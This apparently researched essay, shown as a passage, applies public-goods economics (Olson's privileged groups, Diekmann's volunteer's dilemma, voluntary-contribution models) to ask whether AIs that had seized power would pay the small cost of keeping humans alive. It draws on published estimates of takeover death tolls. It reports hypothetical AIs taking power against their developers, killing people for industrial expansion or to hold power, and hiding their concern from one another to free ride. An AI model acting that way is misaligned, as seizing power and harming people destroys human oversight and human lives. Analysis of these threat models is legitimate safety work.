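# Privileged groups and whether the most powerful AI's concern settles humanity's fate

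## Human survival as a good that many AIs could pay for

Economists call a group privileged when at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to pay its whole cost alone. The idea also applies in AI safety. Suppose that humans no longer hold decisive power and that a number of AI systems do. Most of what these systems want has nothing to do with people, but several place a slight value on human survival. Keeping humans alive has a cost, and each AI that cares would be content for another to pay it. Human survival then depends on which of them pay, and one might suspect that it depends mostly on the richest.

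An AI "cares" about human survival, in the sense used here, if it would spend some of its resources on human survival for its own sake, whether or not it feels anything. Its resources are whatever it can spend on any purpose, such as energy, raw material, computing hardware and time. They also serve as a measure of its power, because an AI with more of them can achieve more of its goals.

### Public goods and free riding

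A public good benefits everyone who values it, whoever paid for it, and one party's enjoyment does not use it up. Lighting on a private lane shared by five households is an example. Nobody can light the lane for one household and leave it dark for the next, and one person's use of the light leaves just as much for the others.

Suppose that every £100 spent on lamps makes the lane worth £40 more to each of the five households. Each £100 then buys £200 of benefit in total, but the household that spends it gets only £40 back. If all five put in £100, each enjoys £200 of light and comes out £100 ahead. A household that keeps its money while the other four pay does better still, because it enjoys £160 of light for nothing. Leaving others to pay for a public good one values is called free riding, and on these numbers every household has reason to do it, so the lane stays dark.

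The dark lane is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing their own choice alone. A household that bought £100 of lamps alone would end up £60 worse off. The lane can therefore stay dark even though all five households would prefer it lit.

Human survival has the same structure for AIs that care about the outcome itself. If one AI uses its resources to keep humans alive, a second AI that also wants humans alive gets what it wants. The first cannot withhold this result from the second, and the second's satisfaction does not reduce the first's. So each has reason to hope that the other will do it.

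AIs would be less tempted to free ride if they wanted something slightly different from human survival itself. An AI that wanted to be the rescuer, as some donors want their name on the building, would not accept another AI's rescue as a substitute. The same is true of an AI that expected some outside party to reward it for the rescue. In both cases, part of the benefit would go only to the AI that did the rescuing.

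Writers on AI policy often make a more familiar claim that sounds similar, that AI safety is a global public good among states. A government that stops a reckless company from building a dangerous system protects every other country too, but bears the expense and loses commercial ground itself, so governments have reason to do too little. These governments are human institutions protecting their own citizens while humans still have control, and a treaty, a subsidy or a threat of sanctions can change their incentives. When AIs hold the power, their only stake in human survival is a preference for it, and humans have nothing to contribute, so any protection has to come from the AIs' own preferences and resources.

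### What sparing humans would cost

AIs that had taken power against their developers' wishes would be unlikely to care much about people. Even slight concern matters, though, because keeping humans alive may take only a tiny fraction of what those AIs would own.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might act against their developers, estimated how much AIs would lose by sparing humanity. He assumed that AIs with effectively all power would expand industry at enormous speed, and that this would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere for energy and material. To spare people, the AIs would have to slow down a little, which he thought would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, each month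 of delay would put a few more distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He estimated that the total loss would probably be well under one billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use.

The share of resources needed depends on how much the AIs preserve. Of the options he considered, uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running them as software, would take the least, something like one trillionth of resources. Keeping people physically alive, in shelters if necessary, would take more. Sparing the Earth's environment would take still more, though he thought it would probably be less than a billionth. The AIs would give up nearly all of these resources at the start. In comments under the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimated that giving humans a whole star some decades later would take a negligible share of the resources in the galaxies.

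Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, had reached similar figures earlier. He was replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humanity. He equated a trillionth of humanity's present resources with $100 a year from the whole species, so a billionth would be $100,000 a year.

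These are shares of the AIs' combined resources, so when there are several AIs, the same amount is a larger share of what any one of them holds. An AI with a thousandth of the total would have to spend a millionth of its own resources to cover a billionth of the total by itself. A small AI therefore needs much more concern than a large one before it would cover the whole amount.

AIs also might not spare humans even if doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt listed several ways a weak motive to spare them could fail. An impatient AI might value the lost month far more than a patient one would. Companies and governments rarely get round to small, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, and AIs might be no better. If AIs were competing in an industrial race, sparing humans might take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. And an AI with a slight preference for human survival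 might not be willing to spend even a slight share of its resources on it. Several readers of his notes attacked the assumption that it would.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt also guessed that if AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die, averaging over the possible outcomes, and that the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. By a takeover he meant that AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. He counted as dead anyone whom an AI had altered without consent into an extremely different person.

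Most of the reasoning concerns industrial expansion. He began with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive and a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to save them, which gives a chance of roughly 70% that a small motive exists and suffices. He then allowed a 30% chance that the motive is large, worth more than a thousandth, which would probably override most of the obstacles. He also allowed for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He ended with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

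AIs could also kill for reasons unrelated to industry. Training might leave an AI with a preference that requires killing people or remaking them, and Greenblatt gave this a 4% chance of causing extinction. AIs might also kill people to win or keep power. He thought that this would kill about a quarter of people on average in worlds where industry had not already killed everyone, with a 5% chance of extinction.

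By his own account, tiny motives to spare humans help mainly against the risk from industrial expansion. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humans is unlikely to give up a real advantage in a fight for control. So even if many AIs care slightly about people and one of them reliably provides the resources to spare them, this addresses about 15 of the roughly 25 percentage points of extinction risk. The rest comes from situations in which sparing people would require a large sacrifice or in which some AI wants them dead.

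Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his numbers deserve no more weight than that. He later raised one estimate in a comment, giving a 35% chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something as bad to them. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

Much of the 85% has nothing to do with AIs valuing people. Greenblatt included motives that come from trade. Aliens whom the AIs later meet might pay for living humans, or the AIs might strike acausal bargains, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Asked how trade compared with intrinsic concern, he guessed a split of 60% to 40%. An AI that preserves humans for a buyer keeps the payment, so only the intrinsic part makes survival a public good among the AIs. In one comment he gave about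 a 35% chance that AIs care enough about human survival for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. In another he put the chance of slight kindness above 50%. The two comments use slightly different thresholds, but the gap gives a fair idea of how imprecise any such estimate is.

John Clark Levin, replying in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, thought Greenblatt had put too much weight on intermediate outcomes. He argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that either they would win early or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them. He also doubted that a rogue AI would carefully calculate its gains and losses in galaxies. In his reading, when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into something closer to delusion or malice. Levin gave a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills under 1% of humanity, an 8% chance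 that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. Given a takeover, he expected about 89% of people to die. That last figure is a less direct measure of extinction than it seems, because Levin put the remnant in the same category as extinction, even though an AI that keeps a remnant has spent something on human survival.

His point about irrationality is more serious, because every calculation of who would spend resources on human survival assumes that AIs notice when they can get something they mildly want with few resources, and then act on it.

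### Would AIs care even slightly?

Soares's post mainly explains why an AI with no concern at all for humans would kill everyone. It could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and the Earth would freeze without the sun. Humans who have built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it. Christiano largely accepted that an indifferent AI would be deadly, but he objected that total indifference is unlikely. He argued that if sparing humanity would take a billionth of the AI's resources or less, the only question that matters is whether the AI cares at all.

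Christiano's best argument starts from how small a share of an AI's resources human survival would take. He observed that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. They also give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, and he put this kindness at more than a millionth of their resources. Anyone confident that AIs will fall below a trillionth must therefore be confident that they will be a million times less kind than humans, the only known example of highly intelligent minds. He also doesn't see what would remove so small a trait, since keeping it takes almost no resources. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind, which seems to him to push them towards kindness at least as strongly as evolution pushed humans. He conceded that training would wear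 kindness away if it went on long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

One example is thin support for a general rule, as Christiano's critics quickly pointed out, but it seriously weakens the claim of near-certainty he was arguing against. He could see the chance of slight concern falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people, once it has become extremely capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of getting AI to want what its makers intend. That claim is open to Christiano's reply, but Soares also has a better argument. He grants that some faint preference about people may well survive and asks what it would be a preference for. He denies that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the wishes of all the fish in the world, but not if the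 same money could help the fish grow into wiser creatures with better wishes. A benefactor with even slightly different tastes tends to change its beneficiaries into what it considers better.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI's larger preferences would distort a small preference for "free people getting what they want". Similarly, people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Even without that distortion, the phrase has many readings. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for the end of the world. It might hold humanity forever to the moral outlook of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them.

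Christiano found this an odd picture of kindness. He thought that most people who try to help a creature and see that it hates the help will try something else, and that respecting others' wishes does not require a deep theory of what those wishes are. Soares answered that the creatures might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. Neither persuaded the other, though Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a badly aligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them.

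Christiano has the stronger argument on bare survival, because most of Soares's examples contain living people, however unhappy. Soares's worry still holds for survival in a form that people would recognise as their own, and Greenblatt's definition would count some of the warped humans in Soares's examples as dead. Christiano never offered slight kindness as a reason for comfort. In the exchange with Soares, he estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions, most likely through fighting between AIs. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and that most people could die. That warning is about the likelihood and death toll of a takeover, and it doesn't change the argument about kindness.

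When there are several AIs, the dispute affects whether survival is a public good, because it is one only among AIs that would count the same outcome as success. If one AI wants people left alone and another wants them improved, the first AI's spending may be worth nothing to the second, and the two could work against each other.

Having more AIs helps only up to a point. Suppose each of five AIs independently had Greenblatt's 35% chance of caring enough. The chance that at least one did would be about 88%. But AIs trained on similar data with similar methods are unlikely to be independent, so the gain would be smaller. More AIs also make it more likely that one would benefit from mass death, a risk Greenblatt warned about for rogue AIs in general.

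Suppose several AIs each care only a little about people staying alive and recognisably themselves. Some have far more resources than others, some may care more than others, and each would rather another AI provided the resources this requires. Whose concern determines whether any of them does, that of the most powerful AI, that of the AI that cares most, or the combined concern of them all?

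## Privileged groups: when one member has reason to pay alone

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains when a group will pay for something that all its members want. Olson argued, against many earlier writers on politics, that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it. A worker gets the higher wage whether or not he pays his union dues, so a large group of self-interested people will usually do nothing unless somebody compels them or rewards them individually. Small groups sometimes manage without either, because one member may gain enough to make it worth paying for everybody.

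Olson had people and firms in mind, but his reasoning applies to any members that can compare what they would gain with what they would give up. An AI with a slight preference for human survival can make that comparison. Its gain can be measured as the most resources it would give up for humans to survive.

### The test for paying alone

Olson illustrated the idea with property owners who want a cut in property tax. The whole group gains G from the cut, one owner gains V, and the campaign costs C. The owner of a vast estate gets a larger share of G than the owner of a cottage. An owner gains by paying for the whole campaign if V is greater than C. Olson also wrote this condition in terms of shares, so that a member has reason to pay alone if its share of the group's gain, V/G, is greater than C/G. If any member meets this condition, the group will presumably get what it wants.

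He treated this separately from how much the group will buy. Shared benefits often can't be bought in small amounts, and the first unit tends to be expensive, since somebody may have to set up an organisation before the group can achieve anything. Keeping humans alive could be like this, because half a shelter may save nobody. In the simplest case, then, humans survive if the AIs cover the full cost and die otherwise.

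Suppose that two AIs, A and B, care about human survival. A would give up at most 0.09 units of resources for it, and B at most 0.05, so together they would give up at most 0.14. Only the ratios matter, so the units could be billionths of everything within the AIs' reach. What happens depends on how many units human survival requires.

| Cost of survival | A's gain if it pays alone | B's gain if it pays alone | Joint gain |
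|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

Before anyone pays for it, survival is worth 0.14 to the two AIs together: 0.09 to A (64%) and 0.05 to B (36%). At a cost of 0.06, or 43% of the total, only A has reason to pay alone. At 0.04, either AI would pay if it were sure that the other would not. At 0.12, neither would pay alone, although the two together would gain from paying. At 0.20, survival costs more than it is worth to both combined, so coordination would not help. The total leaves out the humans' own wish to live because they have no resources to contribute.

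### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

A and B are a privileged group, in Olson's sense, when survival costs 0.04 or 0.06. At those costs, it is not an equilibrium for both of them to do nothing. If the cost is 0.06 and A sees that nobody else will save the humans, A does better by saving them. In the unlit lane of the previous section, no household could gain by buying lamps alone, so the lane could stay dark.

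An intermediate group has no member that would pay alone, but it is small enough that members notice whether the others are helping. A and B form such a group when the good costs 0.12. If A paid 0.08 and B paid 0.04, each would gain 0.01, and any split in which A pays between 0.07 and 0.09 would leave neither worse off. But if each expects the other to pay nothing, each does best to pay nothing too. Olson called the outcome indeterminate and thought such a group needs at least some tacit coordination.

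Members also have to communicate, bargain and perhaps maintain an organisation, which is worthwhile for A and B only if it uses up less than their joint gain of 0.02. Since neither AI can do without the other, each can also hold out for nearly all of that gain. Olson's economics dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), is more optimistic about small groups, which he expected to get what they wanted through voluntary bargaining if they had enough time. AIs might bargain quickly, but they might also have little time if the alternative to a deal is an industrial expansion that kills everyone.

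In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. If the same 0.14 were divided equally among a thousand AIs, each would give up 0.00014 for human survival. If survival cost 0.06, it would be worth more than twice its cost to the group, but an AI that paid alone would spend over 400 times what survival was worth to it. Olson was certain that a latent group would get nothing without what he called selective incentives: rewards for members who contribute or punishments for those who don't. Unions, for instance, often made membership a condition of employment. An outside buyer who paid an AI for keeping humans alive would also be offering a selective incentive.

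### What "privileged" leaves open

A privileged group need not be small, though Olson wrote so much about small groups that the two are easy to confuse. A and B are a group of only two, but they are not privileged when the good costs 0.12. A thousand AIs that would each give up 0.05 for something costing 0.04 are privileged, because any one of them would pay for it alone. Olson admitted in a footnote that a large group might get a very small amount of a cheap enough good this way. He thought this had no practical importance, since the things large groups want generally cost far more than they are worth to any one member. Human survival could be an exception. If Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano are roughly right that sparing humanity would take a billionth of the AIs' resources or less, even a large population of AIs might include some that would pay the whole amount.

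What an AI would give up depends on both its resources and its concern, so a rich AI does not necessarily pass the test. An AI with 9 units of resources that would spend 1% of them on human survival has the same V, 0.09, as an AI with 0.1 units that would spend 90%. Olson's "largest" member of a group is the one with the most to gain from the shared benefit, who need not be the wealthiest. If a third AI held a hundred times the resources of A and B combined but cared nothing for people, every number in the table would stay the same as long as it neither helped nor interfered.

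A privileged group also doesn't need a dominant member. At a cost of 0.04, A and B can both pay, and they could be nearly equal in power. An AI whose concern was too slight would fail the test, however far ahead of the others it was. The member that pays needs no authority over the others. It pays because it would rather spend the resources than lose the result, and the others benefit without having agreed to anything.

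### Too much of the bill and too little of the good

At a cost of 0.06, A pays everything and B pays nothing. A's net gain is 0.03 and B's is 0.05, so the AI that cares less about human survival gains more. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He meant a disproportion between what members pay and what they receive, and intended no moral judgment. He thought it might help explain why large countries carry so much of the burden in alliances such as NATO.

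A could try to make B contribute by threatening to let the humans die. But B knows that carrying out the threat would leave A 0.03 worse off. Olson thought that such threats would rarely be credible, and that the larger member would often find bargaining not worth the trouble, because a member with little at stake can't be pushed into contributing much. B would never contribute more than 0.05. An AI with a reputation for carrying out its threats would be in a stronger position, though Olson's simple model doesn't include reputation.

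He also knew that his model was too simple. If A spends a lot on survival, it has less left over and will value what remains more highly. B has received survival without contributing, so it has resources to spare and may want more of it. In many cases, these income effects keep the largest member from being the only contributor. They matter most when AIs can contribute amounts of any size, as in the next section's model. They make little difference in an all-or-nothing case where the required contributions are small.

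Privileged groups also tend to buy too little of a shared good when more of it is available. Suppose the first 0.06 keeps people alive in shelters, and another 0.05 would preserve the Earth's environment. Preserving the environment is worth 0.045 to A and 0.025 to B. Together they value it at 0.07, more than its cost, but neither would pay 0.05 for it alone, so A buys only the shelters.

Under Olson's general rule, a member acting alone stops buying more of the good when its share of the extra gain equals the extra cost. The group would do best to continue until the whole extra gain equalled the extra cost. If A gets 64% of every gain, it stops when one more unit of spending would still bring the two AIs about 1.56 units of gain between them. The shortfall is smaller when one member has a larger share, and it would vanish if that member had all of the gain. Otherwise, to remove it, the members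 would have to divide the cost of each addition in the same proportions as the benefit. Here A would pay about 0.032 towards the environment and B about 0.018, and both would come out ahead.

The shortfall matters less for whether humanity survives than for how well the survivors live. A group that is privileged with respect to bare survival may still give the survivors much less than a decent life, even when its members would jointly prefer to provide one.

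### When either AI could pay

Olson noticed that a privileged group could also fail completely. If every member could provide the good alone, each might refuse in the mistaken belief that another would do it. He thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake forever. That is reasonable for something like a tax campaign, since the members can try again next year, but AIs that let humanity die while waiting for each other would have no second chance.

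The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) turned this problem into a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everybody. Each player would rather someone else volunteered, but would rather volunteer than have nobody do it. Each household in the lane did best by not paying, whatever the others did, but a player's best choice in this game depends on what the others do, so each player has to guess.

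A and B face this game when survival costs 0.04 and each has to decide without seeing the other's choice. The game has two equilibria in which one AI certainly pays. If A pays, each gains 0.05. If B pays, A gains 0.09 and B gains 0.01. Humans survive in both equilibria and the joint gain is 0.10, but each AI prefers the one where the other pays.

The game has another equilibrium, in which each AI pays only with some probability. An AI will do that only if paying and not paying are equally good for it. If A pays, it gets 0.05 for certain. If it doesn't, it gets 0.09 when B pays and nothing otherwise, so its two options are equal when B pays about 56% of the time (0.05/0.09). If B pays, it gets 0.01 for certain. If it doesn't, it gets 0.05 when A pays and nothing otherwise, so its options are equal when A pays 20% of the time. At these rates, nobody pays about 36% of the time (80% × 44%). Both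 pay about 11% of the time, and half of their combined spending is then wasted. The expected joint gain is 0.06, compared with 0.10 when one of them reliably pays.

It seems backwards that the AI with more at stake volunteers less. The reason is that each AI's probability has to keep the *other* one undecided. B gains so little from paying that it will hesitate only if A is quite unlikely to pay. A gains a lot from paying, so it will hesitate only if B is quite likely to. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, worked this out for any number of unequal players. If V is a player's own value, C its own cost and N the number of players, the chance that the player does not volunteer is

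(V/C) × (the product of C/V over all players)^(1/(N−1))

as long as this comes out between 0 and 1 for everyone. With two players it always does. Diekmann pointed out how odd the implications are. If three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, the formula makes the swimmer the least likely to jump in.

More concern from A still helps in this equilibrium, but only by making B more likely to volunteer. If A would give up 0.16 for human survival instead of 0.09, A would still volunteer 20% of the time, because that figure depends on B's stake. B would volunteer 75% of the time, because at any lower rate A would rather pay than rely on B. The chance that nobody pays would fall from 36% to 20%.

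### Why the stronger member might pay after all

Diekmann doubted that real people would behave like this, and two theories supported his doubt. One comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people trying to coordinate without communicating look for an outcome that stands out. The obvious candidate here is that the player who can volunteer most easily does so. Everybody expects the swimmer to jump in, so nobody else does, and the swimmer knows that nobody else will.

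The other theory, by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, chooses among several equilibria by favouring the one that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. Suppose that A and B each think the other is as likely to pay as not. A gets 0.05 by paying and 0.045 on average by not paying, so it pays. B gets 0.01 by paying and 0.025 on average by not paying, so it doesn't. Their uncertainty leads them to the equilibrium in which A pays. Diekmann, with a proof sketched by Selten, extended this result to groups with one strong player and any number of equally weak ones.

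Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, added an evolutionary argument. Small departures from the equilibrium with random choices grow. If B's chance of paying falls slightly below 56%, A does better to pay every time, and then B has no reason to pay. A small push in the opposite direction could leave B paying instead, but a wider range of starting points leads to A paying.

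These arguments all assume that both AIs know who is stronger. A also has a motive to hide its concern for humans, because if B believed A had none, B would pay and A would gain 0.09 instead of 0.05. B could try the same trick, and the humans would be in danger if both succeeded.

### What people did in the laboratory

Diekmann tested the theories on 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the 301 who had understood the game. Each student saw all the payoffs and made one decision, for a benefit of 100 points (10 German marks). When one player's cost was 20 points and the other's was 80, 84% of the low-cost players volunteered and 7% of the high-cost players did. The equilibrium with random choices predicts 20% and 80%, respectively. Low-cost players also volunteered more often than high-cost players in the other unequal pairs, and the larger the difference in costs, the more reliably they volunteered.

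So people in pairs do expect the stronger one to act. However, the difference in strength affected who volunteered far more than how often nobody did. Diekmann did not match his students with partners, but if he had paired them at random, nobody would have volunteered in about 15% of the pairs with costs of 20 and 80. The equilibrium with random choices gives 16%.

In groups of five where volunteering cost one player 40 and the others 50, the stronger player's lower cost had no clear effect on whether they volunteered. Of these low-cost players, 30% volunteered, compared with 28% of players in groups where everyone's cost was 50. More than half of the high-cost players volunteered, an unusual result that Diekmann suspected was a fluke.

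Practice seems to help larger groups. Przepiorka and Diekmann had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which a thief could take money from two or five victims, and any one victim could pay to get everybody's money back. Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners. When all victims faced the same cost, each victim paid 47% of the time in pairs and 24% in groups of five. When one victim had a lower cost, that victim paid 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five. By the last five of the 15 rounds in the main analysis, these figures were 90% and 84%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Przepiorka and Diekmann had not predicted this learning effect and presented it as a conjecture to be tested again.

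They also cited an earlier field experiment in which trained nurses who heard someone fall from a ladder were as likely to help with another person present as alone, while students were less likely to help when someone else was there. They noted too that in groups of chimpanzees facing a similar problem, the highest-ranking animal acted alone, and that acting was less of a burden for high-ranking animals.

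Other results are mixed. Healy and Pate, in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteer significantly less when their own cost is higher. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, looked at the idea that the low-cost player will volunteer when this is the safer choice for uncertain players, and found that it does not necessarily hold.

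The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about AIs is that the known differences between players were in cost. Diekmann and Przepiorka varied how much players had to pay and gave everyone the same benefit. AIs deciding about human survival would differ mostly in how much they cared, and another AI's concern is much harder to observe than a stated price. The students in Zurich also improved with repetition, which AIs could not do if the decision came only once.

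### What happens as the number of AIs grows

With N identical AIs, the equilibrium with random choices is easier to calculate. Paying gives an AI a certain V − C. Not paying gives it V unless all the others also decline. If each AI declines with probability q, the chance that the other N − 1 all decline is q^(N−1), and the two choices are equally good when this equals C/V. Therefore

q = (C/V)^(1/(N−1))

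and the chance that all N of them decline is

(C/V)^(N/(N−1)).

As N grows, each AI becomes less likely to pay. Psychologists call this tendency diffusion of responsibility, after John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments, in which people were slower to help in an emergency when they thought others were present. The chance that nobody pays rises with N, but it stays below C/V because the exponent is always greater than 1.

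| Cost divided by value | 2 AIs | 5 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The entries in the table are the rounded chances that no AI acts to ensure humanity's survival. When acting requires an AI to give up much less than it would be willing to, that chance is close to zero, even if there are a hundred AIs and each hopes another will act.

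A similar limit applies when the AIs are unequal. An AI does better to pay for certain if the chance that all the others decline is greater than C/V, the cost divided by the value it places on survival. So in any equilibrium, the chance that nobody pays is at most C/V for the AI that values survival most. For A, with a cost of 0.04, the limit is 44%, and in the equilibrium with random choices the chance is 36%. If the cost were a hundred times lower, the 36% would fall to about 0.004%.

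Two things make this less reassuring. First, C/V compares the resources needed to save humanity with the most an AI would give up to do it, not with everything the AI owns. If saving humanity took a billionth of an AI's resources and the AI would give up at most two billionths, C/V would be a half, and two such AIs would fail a quarter of the time. Second, the limit depends on the AIs judging each other correctly. An AI that was wrongly convinced that another would save humanity might do nothing, however few resources that would take.

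Large groups might do better than the standard formula implies if some players are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds. Brishti Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, found that the chance that somebody volunteers may then fall at first as the group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups, where some players always volunteer and others never do. We don't know whether AIs would dislike unknown odds.

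Olson believed that larger groups were worse at helping themselves because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, a small subset of members is less likely to find it worth providing the benefit, and organising takes more resources. Later economists accepted that individuals contribute less in larger groups but disputed what this means for the total. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), trace one objection to John Chamberlin and several others, who argued that Olson's conclusion depends on members having to divide a fixed benefit. In Esteban and Ray's own model, groups compete for a prize. Larger groups are more likely to win, even when they have to divide the prize, if the burden of each extra unit of effort rises quickly enough for the person making it.

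The objection about dividing the benefit applies directly to human survival, since one AI's satisfaction takes nothing from another's. Suppose that a third AI, willing to give up 0.02, joins A and B when survival costs 0.06. The total value of survival to the group, before the cost, rises from 0.14 to 0.16. A's share of that total falls from 64% to 56%, but the cost as a share of the total also falls, from 43% to about 38%. A's reason to pay is no weaker, because it still gains 0.09 by paying 0.06, and this would be true with a million more AIs in the group.

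## What each AI contributes when all care equally

AIs could also protect humans to different degrees, from bare shelter to the whole Earth. When every extra unit of spending buys some extra protection, each AI has to decide how much to add to what the others are spending.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analyzed a general form of this decision, in which people divide their wealth between private consumption and voluntary gifts to a public good. Economists have since applied their model to military alliances, foreign aid, open-source software and the finances of couples. Under very weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the game in which A and B had to guess who would volunteer had three.

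### How much one AI spends

Suppose that an AI has resources w. It spends g of them on protecting humans and keeps x for its own ends, so x = w − g. Let S stand for what all the other AIs spend on protection and G for the total, S + g. The AI prefers outcomes with a higher value of

α ln G + (1 − α) ln x

Here ln is the natural logarithm. It rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles, so the first units of protection matter far more than later ones. The AI's concern, α, is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.001, the AI values a 1% increase in what it keeps for itself 999 times as much as a 1% increase in protection.

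One more unit of protection adds α/G to this value, while one unit less for the AI's own ends takes away (1 − α)/x. The AI gains from spending more as long as the first figure is larger, and it stops when the two are equal, at

x = G × (1 − α)/α

With α at 0.001, it stops when it has 999 units left for itself for every unit of protection that humans have, no matter who paid for that protection. Putting w − g in place of x and S + g in place of G, and solving for g, gives

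g = αw − (1 − α)S

If the result is negative, the AI spends nothing, because it can't take back what the others have spent.

When no other AI spends anything, S is zero and the AI spends a share α of its resources w on humans. *Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire, 1993) calls this stand-alone amount, αw, the "isolation purchase".

Each unit that the others spend cuts the AI's own spending by 1 − α, which here is 0.999 units. This is because another AI's spending on protection affects this AI in much the same way as a gift of the same amount. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, call w + S a player's "full income". An AI with α at 0.001 wants a thousandth of its full income to go to humans and the rest to go to its own ends. When the others spend one more unit, it wants total protection to rise by only 0.001 units, so it cuts its own contribution by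 0.999 units and spends the saving on its own ends.

The AI stops contributing once the others' total contribution, S, reaches αw/(1 − α), which Andreoni and McGuire call its "free rider inducing supply". This threshold is only slightly higher than the AI's stand-alone amount, which is what it would contribute if nobody else did. An AI with 50 units of resources has a stand-alone amount of 0.05 and stops contributing when the others provide about 0.05005.

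### Dividing the same resources among more AIs

Suppose the AIs hold 100 units of resources between them and each has α = 0.001. This is fairly generous, since Ryan Greenblatt treated a motive worth more than a thousandth as large when he estimated how many people a takeover would kill. A single AI that held all 100 units would spend 0.1 units on protecting humans.

Now divide the 100 units equally among ten AIs. Each has a stand-alone amount of 0.01, and if each spent that much, humans would still get 0.1. But an AI that saw the other nine spending 0.09 would drop out, since 0.01 is about all it takes to make it stop. Every AI is in the same position, so they all cut back. In equilibrium, each spends the same amount g while the other nine spend 9g, which means that

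g = 0.01 − 0.999 × 9g

Each AI contributes a g of about 0.001, for a total of about 0.01. Ten AIs that together control everything protect humans about as well as one AI with a tenth of the resources would. With n equal AIs and total resources W, the exact total is αW/(n − α(n − 1)), which is very close to αW/n when α is small.

Cornes and Hartley give a formula for this dilution. If every contributor would spend half of any extra income on the public good, one more unit of income shared among ten contributors raises total contributions by 1/11 of a unit, and among a hundred contributors by 1/101. If α is 0.001, a lone AI would spend 1/1,000 of any new unit of resources on humans, while ten equal contributors would together spend about 1/10,000 of it.

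The AIs lose from this too. If each of the ten AIs spent 0.01 units of resources, each would give up about 0.009 more than in equilibrium, and protection would rise tenfold. By its own values, each would gain the equivalent of 0.014 units after paying its share.

Dilution comes from dividing a fixed amount of resources among more AIs. Adding AIs that have their own resources never reduces the total spent on humans, as Andreoni and McGuire proved for groups whose members would want more of both the public good and private consumption if they were richer. If ten more AIs join, each with 10 units of its own, the total rises from 0.0100090 to 0.0100095. Whether there are ten AIs of this size or a million, humans get roughly what one of them would have spent alone.

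Ten equal AIs with α at 0.001 would still spend far more than bare survival seems to require. If Greenblatt was right that sparing humanity would take a billionth of all resources or less, that is at most 0.0000001 units here, and the ten AIs together would spend about 100,000 times that. At this level of concern, dividing power affects how well people live but probably not whether they survive. If α were only a billionth, a single AI would spend just about enough to keep people alive, and ten equal AIs would together spend a tenth of that, which might save nobody. AIs that knew a partial effort was useless would then face the same all-or-nothing situation as A and B.

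### Why a near-equal rival gives nothing

Suppose next that one AI holds 50 units and nine others share the remaining 50, with about 5.56 each. Andreoni and McGuire found a quick way to identify who contributes in a group like this. They rank the members from highest to lowest drop-out level, which is the amount of spending by others at which a member would stop contributing. When all care equally, the richest AI comes first. The top member always contributes. Each member after that contributes only if those ranked above it would together provide less than its drop-out level, and the search ends at the first member that fails this test.

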